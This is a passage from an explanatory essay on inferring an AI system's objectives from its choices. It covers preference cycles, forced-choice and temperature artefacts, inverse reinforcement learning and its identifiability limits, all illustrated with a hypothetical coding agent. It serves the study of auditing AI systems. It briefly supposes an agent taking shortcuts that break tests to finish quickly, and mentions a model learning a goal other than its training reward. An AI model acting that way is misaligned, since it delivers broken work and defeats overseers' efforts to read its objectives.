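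The cleanest control is to attach the cue to each option in turn. If the coding agent chooses the patch more often when the patch is labelled "recommended", and asks more often when asking is labelled "recommended", the observer can estimate the cue's effect and subtract it, as with position. Varying the wording lets the observer do the same for phrases that unintentionally favour one option.

### Forced choice

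Many experiments let a model answer only "A" or "B". A model with no view still has to pick one, and the observer can't tell that answer from a firm preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much this affects comparisons between what models say and what they choose. They obtained two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, from each of 24 models. They based the stated ranking on the models' answers about which of two values should take priority in general, and the revealed ranking on their choices in 3,000 dilemmas where each action served certain values.

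When models had to pick a side in both the general questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely from model to model. The researchers then allowed "equal" and "it depends" as answers to the general questions and left those answers out of the ranking. This raised the correlation markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. But when they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

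The rise makes sense if forced answers about values a model barely distinguishes had been adding noise. Every model gave neutral answers to at least 48% of the general questions, so there was a lot of noise to remove. The correlation fell because some models gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma, and a ranking built from the few remaining choices will correlate poorly with anything, whether or not the model acts on its stated values. The 0.7 figure describes how well a model's firmer stated priorities predict what it does when it has to act. Neither it nor the lower figures should be treated as the true match and the other dismissed as an artefact.

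An observer of the coding agent should collect forced choices, and also answers to questions that allow "either is fine" and "it depends". These two answers mean different things, so they should be recorded separately. Suppose the agent still picks the tests over the patch and the patch over asking, but usually answers "either is fine" when the choice is between asking and the tests. Its answers no longer form a cycle, which leaves the much smaller puzzle of why it doesn't prefer the tests to asking, as its other two choices imply it should.

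### Random sampling

Temperature affects how firm a preference looks. If the tests lead by one unit of score, the system chooses them 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, as in the earlier Boltzmann example, but more than 99% of the time at 0.2. At zero, the system always chooses the option with the higher score, so even a tiny position effect can decide a close comparison every time. Buchanan and Foster used a temperature of 1, the nudge preprint used 0.2, and Mahajan and colleagues used zero, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. An observer should keep the temperature fixed, repeat each question, and read the token probabilities where the provider reveals them.

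Longer tasks are harder to control, because one random step early on can change everything that follows. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the errors that models make into a systematic part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result lies from the target, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error.

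Suppose two coding agents each fail two of ten hidden tests on average. The first fails the same two in every run. Its mean squared error across the tests is 0.2, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second fails each test in one run out of five. Its average result on each test is 0.8, so its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Its mean squared error is also 0.2, but its error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2 = 80%. For pass-or-fail tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a test that failed in one run would pass in another.

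Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Even among answers to the same question, the longer half were less consistent than the shorter half, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were no more consistent and perhaps less so. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected. From these results, the researchers predicted that the failures of advanced systems would more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

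Critics replied that an agent's errors can vary even when its goals are coherent. A coding agent that wants only to finish quickly might take a different shortcut in each run and break different tests each time. Its errors would be mostly variance, although its objective never changed. A poker player who bluffs at random, as good play requires, has the same kind of variability. Bias doesn't imply a wrong goal either, because an agent that can't solve a problem and fails it the same way every time is also biased. Some critics also called the main finding trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes. That objection is weaker, because the random share of the errors doesn't have to grow with difficulty. In the example above, a test that an agent almost never passes contributes almost pure bias.

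Hägele and colleagues conceded that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured, and that parts of their public summary had overstated the implications. They revised the summary to speak of incoherence in errors, and now say the measure describes what errors look like, not how often they occur. They kept some connection with goals, arguing that a system secretly pursuing another goal would keep bringing about a particular unintended outcome, which would show up as bias.

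This reply works if the observer measures the outcome that the hidden goal concerns. Unit tests won't reveal a wish to finish quickly, but the time spent on each job might. High variance is therefore a reason to collect more runs and look at other outcomes, but it doesn't show that the agent lacks a stable objective.

### Redescribing the options

Some contradictions remain because the observer described the options too coarsely, for example by ignoring a deadline. If the coding agent chose asking over the full tests only when the tests would have finished too late, its choices fit a single ranking, from most to least preferred: tests in time, patch, asking, tests too late. The observer can check this by offering all three pairs both with and without the deadline. If the explanation is right, neither set of choices will contain a cycle.

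An earlier promise can have the same effect, but it is harder to check. Suppose the agent promised the user at the start to ask before running anything long. Running the tests breaks that promise when asking is the other option, but not when the only alternative is the patch, because the agent has no chance to ask. The agent could then prefer running the tests with no chance to ask over the patch, the patch over asking, and asking over running the tests in breach of the promise. The difference between the two kinds of "tests" depends on the other option offered.

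The philosopher John Broome discusses a case like this in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. His preferences are consistent if we count staying at home when he could have visited Rome and staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering as different options. He ranks the first highest, followed by visiting Rome, mountaineering, and then the second.

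Splitting options according to what they were compared with can always remove the inconsistency. With three options, splitting just one is enough to make any set of pairwise choices fit a ranking, even a cycle, because no chain of comparisons then leads back to where it started. With more options the observer may need more splits, but labelling every option with its whole menu always suffices, since no option then appears in two choices. Even an agent that chose by tossing coins would pass, so transitivity would rule out nothing. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović examines attempts to rescue transitivity in this way and discusses Broome's warning that they can empty it of content.

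Broome responds by restricting the splitting. We may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Breaking a promise or missing a deadline is such a difference, but being first on a list or merely having been offered alongside the patch is not.

*Moderate Humeans*, who disagree with Broome about which differences it is rational to care about, accept any preferences as long as they are coherent. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends them by arguing that standard decision theory assumes a description of the options that already captures everything relevant to the agent, so the theory can't be used to judge whether that description is legitimate. This may be a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help an observer of an AI system, who is still trying to find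 out what is relevant to the agent.

Broome's restriction is still a sensible place to start, since it stops the observer from inventing a distinction for every awkward choice. It isn't enough on its own, because an AI system might care about something that no person would have reason to care about. The observer also has to change only the proposed difference and check whether the choice changes. If the promise explains the cycle, then without the promise the coding agent should choose the tests over asking the user. It should also keep similar promises in other jobs. If it freely breaks them everywhere else, the promise probably isn't why it asked the user.

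### When to explain an inconsistency by objectives

An inconsistency is worth explaining in terms of the system's objectives if it meets three conditions. It must keep the same direction when the observer swaps the positions of the options, changes the wording and offers a neutral answer. It must be too large to be sampling error. Finally, it must remain after the observer accounts for any differences between the options that are justified and have been tested separately.

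To check the coding agent's cycle, the observer could ask about each of the three pairs in both orders and five wordings, repeating each combination twenty times, for 600 runs in total. With 200 answers per pair, the standard error is at most about 3.5 percentage points, so majorities of 60% in all three pairs would be unlikely to arise by chance. The cycle should also appear under each wording taken alone, because repeated answers to one badly worded question mostly reflect its wording. If the majority for asking over the tests drops to 52% once the order is balanced, the observer has not established that there is a cycle.

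## Fitting one reward function with a model of mistakes

If the agent's choices still look inconsistent after these checks, it may still be pursuing a single objective and making mistakes. The observer can test this by fitting one reward function together with a planner that sometimes errs, and seeing how well the pair predicts the agent's choices.

### How the fitting works

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an assumption about the form of the reward, usually a weighted sum of features:

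R(s, a) = θ₁f₁(s, a) + θ₂f₂(s, a) + …

For the coding agent, the features might be the chance that the code works, the minutes saved, and how closely the result matches the request. Each weight θ measures how much one feature counts.

Next, the observer assumes how reward becomes action. An action's immediate reward isn't enough for this, since running the tests now may prevent a bug report next week. Its *Q-value* adds what the agent can expect later:

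Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over possible next states s′, P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from s to s′, and V(s′) is the value of being there. A planner then turns the Q-values into a probability for each action.

The observer multiplies the probabilities of all the agent's choices to get the *likelihood* of the observed behaviour. Then they adjust the weights to raise the likelihood, recomputing the Q-values after each change, until no change raises it further.

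Suppose the coding agent picked the tests over the patch in 88 of 100 runs. An observer who starts with equal values for both expects 50, so the tests must be worth more to the agent. The usual planner gives 73 if the gap in value is one unit and 88 if it is two, so the observer settles on two. Fitting several weights works the same way. Rawat and Rust show that, for each weight, the slope of the log-likelihood is the feature's observed total minus the total expected under the current weights. If the agent's code works more often than expected, the observer raises the weight on working code.

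### From perfect agents to noisy ones

The earliest of these methods had no room for mistakes. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed policy was optimal and asked which reward functions would make it so. The answer is a set of constraints: in every state, the chosen action's Q-value must be at least as high as that of any alternative. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives a simpler form for rewards that depend only on the current state. The immediate reward is then the same whatever the agent does, so it cancels, leaving

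Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where a* is the chosen action. The values V are themselves sums of the unknown rewards, weighted by how often and how soon the agent visits each state. So these are linear inequalities in the rewards, and their solutions are exactly the reward functions that make the policy optimal.

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies these constraints, so the observer needs another rule to choose among the solutions. Ng and Russell proposed taking the reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. But the constraints require every observed choice to be correct. If the coding agent runs the tests 99 times and ships the patch once in the same state, the one slip counts as much as the 99 other choices, because each action must be at least as good as the other and the two must therefore be equally good.

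Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed instead to copy an expert's performance. Their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but its policy performs almost as well as the expert under that function. For linear rewards, matching the expert's feature totals is enough to achieve this. The method is therefore useful for building a robot that performs the expert's task, but not for finding out what the expert wanted.

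*Maximum-entropy IRL*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed from 2008, keeps the matching of feature totals and adds a rule for choosing among the many policies that match. It picks the most random one, on the grounds that any other would assume something the data don't support. Working this out leads to the Boltzmann formula:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The *precision* β is the inverse of the temperature in the last section. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect choice. Every action now has some probability, so a slip makes a reward function less likely without ruling it out. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart's method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers in data held back from the fitting. The classic version needs a complete list of states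 and the odds of moving between them, which nobody has for a software repository. Later versions replace these with neural networks and sampled behaviour.

*Bayesian IRL*, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, assigns a probability to each possible reward function instead of choosing a single best guess. Suppose the observer initially considers gaps of 0, 1 and 2 between the tests and the patch equally likely, and assumes a precision of 1. The agent then runs the tests three times in a row. This has a 12.5% chance of happening if the gap is 0, 39% if it is 1 and 68% if it is 2, so Bayes' rule gives the three gaps probabilities of 10%, 33% and 57%. On the fourth run the agent ships the patch, and the probabilities become 25%, 42% and 33%. The most likely gap is now 1 instead of 2, but the observer can see from the probabilities that all three are still plausible after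 four runs.

The two methods also treat the randomness of future choices differently. In Bayesian IRL, the agent computes Q-values as if it will choose perfectly from the next step on, even though it will keep making mistakes. In maximum-entropy IRL, the value of reaching a state takes into account the randomness of the choices that follow. The difference disappears when the agent makes only one choice, but it can matter over a long session.

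### Reading values from choice frequencies

With two options, the Boltzmann formula reduces to

P(tests) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q(tests) − Q(patch)))).

If the agent runs the tests 88% of the time, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, or e², so β times the reward gap must be about 2. A gap of 2 with a β of 1 fits, and so does a gap of 1 with a β of 2. In the first case the agent cares more about the difference but chooses less carefully. We can't tell the two cases apart by observing more runs of the same choice.

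The ratio between gaps is easier to recover, provided the precision stays the same. If the agent picks the patch over asking 73% of the time, β times that gap is 1, so the patch beats asking by half as much as the tests beat the patch, whatever β is. (Rewards are ambiguous in other ways too, which the next section takes up.)

The patch with an unrequested rewrite, the dominated choice from earlier, does worse than the plain patch on all three features, so any positive weights give it a lower reward. Suppose its reward is three units lower under the weights fitted to the agent's other choices, and the precision is 1. By the formula, the agent then chooses it over the plain patch 4.7% of the time. An observer who sees four or five such choices in a hundred runs therefore doesn't need to change the weights or the precision.

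If the agent chooses the rewrite 30 times in a hundred, β times the gap must be about 0.85. The observer could shrink the weights or lower the precision, but either change would also imply more mistakes in choosing between the tests and the patch, where the agent has been fairly reliable. If the agent chooses the rewrite 60 times in a hundred, neither change works, because a Boltzmann agent never chooses the worse of two options more than half the time. The rewrite must then be worth more than the patch, which is impossible with positive weights on the three features. Either one of the weights is negative, or the reward includes something the observer left out, such as a preference for tidying up code.

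The third possibility is that the agent makes a kind of mistake that the Boltzmann formula doesn't describe.

### When the assumed mistakes are wrong

Suppose running the tests lowers the coding agent's reward by one unit now and prevents bug reports that would lower it by three units next week. An agent that planned as far ahead as next week would value testing 2 units more than not testing and, with a precision of 1, would run the tests 88% of the time. But this agent plans only one step ahead, so it values testing 1 unit less than not testing and runs the tests 27% of the time.

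An observer who knows how much reward the agent loses by testing, but assumes that it looks ahead, can explain the 27% only if the prevented bug reports are worth nothing to the agent. The observer therefore concludes that the agent doesn't care about bugs. The agent then moves to the payments service, where a bad patch fails immediately. Now it sees all three units and runs the tests 88% of the time, while the observer still expects 27%. The observer's model fit the original data perfectly, and more of the same data would only have made the observer more confident.

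How bad is this in general? Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured it with simulated people, since nobody knows a real person's reward function or can assign them a bias. A perfect planner computes values by repeating the *Bellman update*,

V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a)[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

until they stop changing. The researchers produced each bias by altering one part of this equation. Replacing the maximum with a Boltzmann average gives noisy choice. Inflating the chances of good outcomes gives optimism, and exaggerating or flattening the odds gives a distorted sense of control. Changing the reward term gives loss aversion. Lowering γ or stopping after a few updates gives short-sightedness, and a further variant gives hyperbolic discounting, which comes up later in connection with temptation.

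They ran the biased planners in 20 randomly generated environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. An observer who knew the exact bias watched up to 30 steps and updated its beliefs about the reward function by Bayes' rule. They scored the observer by *log loss*, which is lower when the observer assigns more probability to the true reward function.

A planner's biases can make its reward function easier to infer. With 30 steps of behaviour, every type of bias except loss aversion, at its best setting, led to better inference than perfect planning, and optimism did best. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

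A driving simulation shows why. A car has to merge into a lane between two slower cars, and the observer must work out which of four weights the driver puts on keeping up speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, so the observer learns almost nothing. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead merges calmly if the weight is low, but goes off the road to overtake if it is high enough. The observer gained about half of the information needed to identify the weight when the driver planned three steps ahead, but only 0.3% when the driver planned seven.

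Chan and colleagues express this as *mutual information*, which is how much knowing the policy reduces uncertainty about the reward. A bias helps when it makes behaviour depend more on the reward. Their proof for Boltzmann choice uses just two actions, one worth 0 and the other worth a positive whole number θ. A perfect agent always takes the second, whether θ is 1 or 1,000. A Boltzmann agent takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which differs for every θ, so θ can be determined exactly from its policy.

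The proof assumes that the observer knows both β and the whole policy. In practice, the observer has to estimate the policy from the agent's choices, and mistakes are most informative when the two actions are close in value. With β = 1, the agent takes the better action 99.3% of the time if θ is 5 and 99.8% if θ is 6. Distinguishing these rates reliably would take well over a thousand choices.

The researchers then had the observer assume Boltzmann noise regardless of the agent's actual bias. This worsened the observer's inferences far more than any difference between the biases themselves, and could make them worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one grid, a short-sighted agent heads for a small reward nearby because it can't see the larger one farther off. The observer infers that the far reward isn't much larger than the near one.

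The observer didn't need to know the exact bias to avoid most of this. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength still beat assuming Boltzmann noise. So did assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as a low γ for an agent that stopped planning after a few steps. But inferring the reward better from a biased agent than from a perfect one required a precise model of the bias. These results come from small simulations, and Chan and colleagues present them as an analysis, not a practical method. For the coding agent, they mean that finding out whether it looks ahead is more useful than watching it make the same choice another thousand times.

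### Fitting rewards to language models

Two papers by largely the same team, mostly at Imperial College London, apply these methods to language models. The models were trained by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which uses a score meant to reflect what people prefer. In both papers, a classifier that detects toxic text provided the score, so the researchers knew the training reward and could compare it with the reward they inferred.

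In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) used models from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families, ranging from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they took one continuation of about 20 tokens from the original model and one from the detoxified model, and treated the second as preferred. They used the model's internal representations to turn each text into a list of numbers, then looked for weights on those numbers that would explain the preferences.

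The first of the audit's three stages uses Bayesian IRL with the two-option Boltzmann formula to produce a spread of plausible weights. The reward inferred for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model ranked the detoxified text first in 75% of pairs, and the one inferred for the 8-billion-parameter model did so in 77%. On a second task, where the training reward was a helpfulness score, the figure was about 73% for both models.

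In the second stage, the researchers add the data in five rounds and check that the spread narrows, treating any widening as a sign of conflict or of a badly specified reward. But narrowing doesn't show that one reward function explains the data. With a Boltzmann likelihood and a bell curve for each weight, a fully converged fit can only narrow as pairs are added, even if the pairs contradict each other. If half of them favoured politeness and half favoured rudeness, the spread would keep narrowing around a weight of zero. In the Llama test, the spread shrank greatly compared with a single round, while accuracy went from 76.0% to 75.2%. The spread was more useful for spotting unfamiliar text. When the researchers planted irrelevant keywords, it separated outputs with the keywords from those without them with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and the toxicity classifier alone scored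 below 0.6.

The third stage retrains the original model on the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the Llama model learned to avoid toxicity by writing fragments like "Edit. And". It wrote fluently with the rewards from later rounds, and became about as non-toxic as when trained on the classifier itself.

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) assumes that some pairs of texts are more informative than others. Its method, *failure-aware IRL*, picks out pairs that the current reward puts in the wrong order or barely separates, and fits a correction to them under stricter requirements. The experiments used four models of 135 to 410 million parameters, with 20,000 pairs for each model family. On Pythia-410M, the inferred reward ranked a preferred text above a dispreferred one with probability 0.922, up from 0.885 with standard maximum-entropy IRL. Retraining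 SmolLM2-360M on the failure-aware reward reduced toxic outputs to about 6%, compared with 9% for a standard IRL reward and 4% for the original classifier.

Patel and colleagues also measured the distance between each inferred reward and the true one, ignoring differences of scale and offset. In their table, the version that finds failures without labels is farthest from the true reward, at 0.82 and 0.85 in its two variants, against 0.71 and 0.69 for the standard methods. This contradicts their text, which says that version came closest. Only the variants that used the true toxicity labels came closer than the standard methods, at 0.63 and 0.67. The label-free method got better at sorting texts even though its inferred reward moved farther from the true one.

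Patel and colleagues prove that the extra requirements shrink the set of acceptable reward functions, but the smaller set need not contain the right one. This is a serious problem for an inconsistent agent, because the pairs on which a correct reward function disagrees with the agent's choices are precisely the agent's mistakes. If the coding agent ships a patch by accident in one run out of ten, failure-aware IRL would focus most on fitting that run. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method may wrongly treat an ambiguous preference as an error.

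### The model's objective or its training reward?

In both studies, the researchers assumed that the detoxified model's text was better than the original model's. The detoxified model never saw the original's text, so it did not choose between them. The inferred reward function separates outputs from before and after training. That is evidence about what the training rewarded, and retraining shows that the inferred reward can have a similar effect on similar prompts. It does not settle whether the trained model acts as if it were pursuing that reward.

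The objective a model learns can differ from its training reward. In CoinRun, the agent was rewarded for touching the coin but learned to go right. If an observer correctly inferred "go right", that answer would look wrong when compared with the training reward on levels where the coin had been moved. A close match to the training reward is therefore good evidence of a correct inference only if the model learned what its trainers rewarded, and an audit is usually trying to find out whether it did.

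Telling two models apart is also easier than ranking one model's options. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) fitted a reward over eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length, to separate answers by GPT-5.1 from answers by the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. The reward scored 0.83 on answers for adults and 0.91 on answers for children, on the same scale where 0.5 is chance. They then used it to pick the best of 16 answers by GPT-OSS-20B, and a judge preferred the pick to a random alternative in only 58% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Wiliński and colleagues think the 16 answers may have been too alike for selection to help much. But an agent's objective has to explain its choices among actions it might actually take, and those are often alike.

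An observer who wants to infer the model's own objective should therefore fit a reward to choices the model makes itself. For the detoxified model, the observer could offer both continuations, in both orders, and record which it picks. For the coding agent, the relevant choices are between running the tests, shipping the patch and asking.

### Signs of a bad fit

Fitting one reward function plus noise will always produce some answer, so the observer has to check whether the answer is any good. The most general check is to compare the fitted model's predictions on new runs with predictions from a table of how often the agent chose each option before. If the table predicts much better, the agent's behaviour has a pattern that the reward function doesn't capture.

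The coding agent's cycle is an extreme case. Suppose the agent follows each of the three preferences two times in three. Every option then wins as often as it loses, so the best-fitting reward function gives all three the same value and predicts an even split for each pair. In 200 choices per pair, the predicted number of wins for the preferred option is 100, but the actual number is about 133, almost five standard errors higher. Under the fitted model, the whole pattern is noise, yet predicting that the agent will choose the option it has usually chosen from that pair would be right two times in three.

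Bad fits also show up when the stakes change. A Boltzmann agent that makes the worse choice 12% of the time when two options differ in value by 2 should do so about 2% of the time when they differ by 4. If the rate stays at 12%, the agent may be lapsing at random, whatever the stakes, and the observer should add a lapse rate to the model before changing the reward function.

Another check is to add an option. If the agent chooses the tests over the patch by 7.4 to 1 when those are the only options, the formula requires the odds between them to stay the same when the agent can also ask. GPT-4o clearly failed this check in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment. An agent that fails it may still have a stable ranking, but the sizes of the fitted reward gaps mean little.

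The observer can also fit short and long sessions separately. If both fits rank the options the same way, but the precision β is 2 for short sessions and 0.5 for long ones, the agent is probably just more careless in long sessions. If the rankings differ, changing β can't explain the difference, because β can scale the gap between two options but can't reverse it.

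## What behaviour alone cannot settle

Even if the observer knew exactly, from unlimited data, how often the coding agent takes each action in each state, more than one reward function would fit, a problem called *partial identifiability*. Some ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the agent's planner, because one planner can turn different reward functions into the same policy. Watching the agent in several environments removes most of that ambiguity. If the observer doesn't know the planner, any reward function can fit, and watching more behaviour doesn't help.

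### When the observer knows the planner

If an agent always chooses perfectly, the observer can't rule out that its reward is zero everywhere, because every policy would then earn the same total and be optimal, including the one observed. A Boltzmann-rational agent with zero reward would choose at random, so the observer can rule out zero reward once such an agent favours one option, but other ambiguities remain.

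Take a simplified coding agent whose code is always in one of two states, untested or tested. From the untested state, it can run the tests, which makes the code tested, or ship the code as it is and start the next job. From the tested state, it delivers the code and starts the next job. Each step later counts for γ = 0.9 as much. Now compare two reward functions:

- *Delivery reward*: 10 for delivering tested code, 3 for shipping untested code, 0 for running the tests.
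- *Testing reward*: 9 for running the tests, 3 for shipping untested code, 0 for delivering tested code.

An agent with the delivery reward gets 10 for handing over tested code and nothing for running the tests. An agent with the testing reward gets 9 for running the tests and nothing for handing over the tested code. In two steps, either agent can test and deliver one job or ship two jobs untested, and rewards in the second step are multiplied by 0.9. Testing and delivering is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the delivery reward and 9 + 0 = 9 under the testing reward. Shipping two untested jobs is worth 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 under both. So both agents always test, and even if they chose noisily, they would make the same mistakes equally often.

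In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues described a general way to construct such pairs, called *potential shaping*. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and let the reward depend on the next state s′ as well as on the current state and action. Then define

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The example uses a potential of 10 for the tested state and 0 for the untested one. The agent loses on leaving a state whatever it gained on entering it, so the intermediate terms cancel. The total changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, which the agent can't control.

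Counting the free numbers shows why some ambiguity is unavoidable. With n states and m actions in each, a policy contains n(m − 1) free numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. A reward function contains nm. The difference is n, or one number per state, which is what a potential supplies. Economists often remove this ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state. Rawat and Rust give the example of a study of people reading serialised fiction, in which the researchers set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. They warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model will still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but may mispredict what people do when circumstances change. A coding agent has no action for which a reward of zero is an equally natural assumption.

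Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which reward functions remain possible for the three usual planners. For Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy agents, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and by a second kind of change, which moves reward between an action's possible results while keeping the action's expected reward the same. The second kind also allows any reward for results that never happen. If the tests never crash, for instance, we can't infer from the agent's behaviour what reward it would get for starting tests that crash.

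This ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the observer watched the agent, because all the remaining reward functions rank every possible policy in the same order. A perfectly rational agent reveals much less, since its behaviour fits any reward function that keeps the same actions best in each state. If the full coding agent always runs the tests, the observer learns that it likes running the tests best, but not whether it would rather ship the patch or ask the user. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal behaviour is guaranteed to reveal the full order of policies only when there is one state and two actions.

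### When the environment changes

Suppose the tests start crashing nine times out of ten, leaving the code untested. An agent with the delivery reward would give up on testing, because shipping everything untested is worth 30 in the long run and retrying the tests each time is worth only about 8. An agent with the testing reward would also give up if its reward of 9 was for finishing the tests, but would keep running tests that crash if the reward was for starting them. The observer couldn't have known whether the reward was for starting or finishing, because the tests had always finished before.

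Changing how much the agent discounts the future also separates the two reward functions. If each step counted 0.4 times as much as the one before it, instead of 0.9 times, testing and delivering would be worth 4 under the delivery reward, less than the 4.2 for shipping twice. The agent with the testing reward would still get 9 for testing.

Skalse and Abate prove that for all three planners, no observer can guarantee a correct inference after such a change, even a tiny one. They measure how differently two reward functions rank policies, from 0 for the same order to 1 for opposite orders. Whatever policy the observer saw, the reward functions that fit it can be up to 1 apart in the new environment. This result covers the worst case. If the chance of a crash rises only from zero to one in a thousand, the agent would need an enormous hidden reward for crashes before its behaviour changed much.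 Ruling out such rewards makes the inference safer, but the observer can only assume that they don't exist.

A 2018 experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues, described by Rawat and Rust, shows the problem in practice. It used a simulated four-legged ant that lost the use of two legs after training. One imitation method had learned a reward that was mixed up with how the original body moved, and its ant failed completely. Fu's method learned a shaping term separate from the reward, and its ant learned to crawl. The method's guarantee holds only if the same action in the same state always has the same result, and if the reward depends only on the state.

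An observer can predict the effect of a fixed bonus without knowing which reward function is correct, as long as nothing else changes. If someone adds a bonus of 2 for each job shipped untested, shipping twice is worth 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 under either reward function, so both agents stop testing. But if someone cuts the reward for delivering tested code by 70%, only the agent with the delivery reward stops testing, because the other gets nothing for delivery.

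The observer can also vary the environment. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different odds of moving between states can determine the reward function up to a constant. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 2016 work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who showed that observing a perfectly rational agent under all possible dynamics leaves only the scale of the rewards and an added constant undetermined. In the example, the observer could make the tests crash on purpose. But these experiments work because the observer knows how the planner would respond to each new environment under each candidate reward function.

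### When the observer is slightly wrong about the planner

Nobody knows an AI system's planner exactly, so it matters how much a small error about the planner changes the inferred objective. Skalse and Abate have an encouraging result: an observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent will still identify the best policies, whatever the exact pattern of the real agent's mistakes, if that agent gives every action some chance and chooses the best actions most often in every state. The short-sighted coding agent from the previous section fails this condition, because it ran the tests only 27% of the time even though testing served its objective better.

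Recovering the full ranking of policies is harder. With the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy planners, the observer can be wrong about how noisy the agent is, because that error only rescales the inferred rewards, but must be right about everything else. An observer who assumes perfect rationality can recover the ranking only if that assumption is exactly right.

Errors about γ or the probabilities of moving between states are worse. For any of the three planners, even an arbitrarily small error can put the inferred reward function at least halfway along the scale from the true one, where the two are almost unrelated. In the example, an observer who assumes γ = 0.9 can't tell the delivery reward from the testing reward, although the best behaviour under each is different when γ = 0.4. A small error about the policy can also reverse the inferred preference, as happens if the agent runs the tests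 50.5% of the time and the observer estimates 49.5%.

This last example works because the agent is nearly indifferent between its options, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof about errors in the policy relies on such agents. The theorems also concern what an observer can guarantee, not what usually happens. In Chan and colleagues' small simulations, a roughly correct model of the agent's bias often helped a lot. I take the theorems as a reason to test an inferred reward function in new conditions, especially when nobody knows how far ahead the agent looks, rather than as proof that approximate models are useless.

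### When the observer doesn't know the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy π and ask what this implies about the planner p and the reward function R, where p(R) = π.

Suppose the coding agent runs the tests when the suite is short and ships the patch when it is long. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

- The agent is rational. Its reward function gives 1 to tests and 0 to the patch when the suite is short, and the reverse when it is long. It picks the action with the higher reward.
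- The agent is anti-rational. Its reward function gives −1 wherever the first one gives 1, and it picks the action with the lower reward.
- The agent ignores its reward function. Its planner runs the tests for short suites and ships the patch for long ones, whatever the rewards are.

The last explanation works with any reward function, so for every policy and every reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. The policy alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. To apply Bayes' rule, the observer needs the probability of the behaviour given each reward function, which depends on the prior probability of each planner. Those priors can't be determined from behaviour alone.

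Anyone who acts on the inferred reward risks a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) about agents that see a corrupted version of their reward. It implies that whatever a helper does on the agent's behalf, some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour makes the helper's loss at least half the maximum possible.

Nobody seriously believes that the coding agent is skilfully pursuing the opposite of what it wants, but our reasons for rejecting that explanation may have nothing to do with how well it fits the agent's behaviour. The anti-rational agent is the clearest case of a problem that also arises with explanations people do take seriously, such as short-sightedness and a preference for speed.

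More environments don't help here. If the observer moves the agent to the payments service, the rational agent picks the highest-scoring action there, and the anti-rational agent, whose scores are all reversed, picks the lowest-scoring one, which is the same action. This happens in every environment because the reversed scores and the reversed choice always cancel. Crashing the tests could separate the delivery reward from the testing reward only because the observer assumed the agent was rational.

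### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

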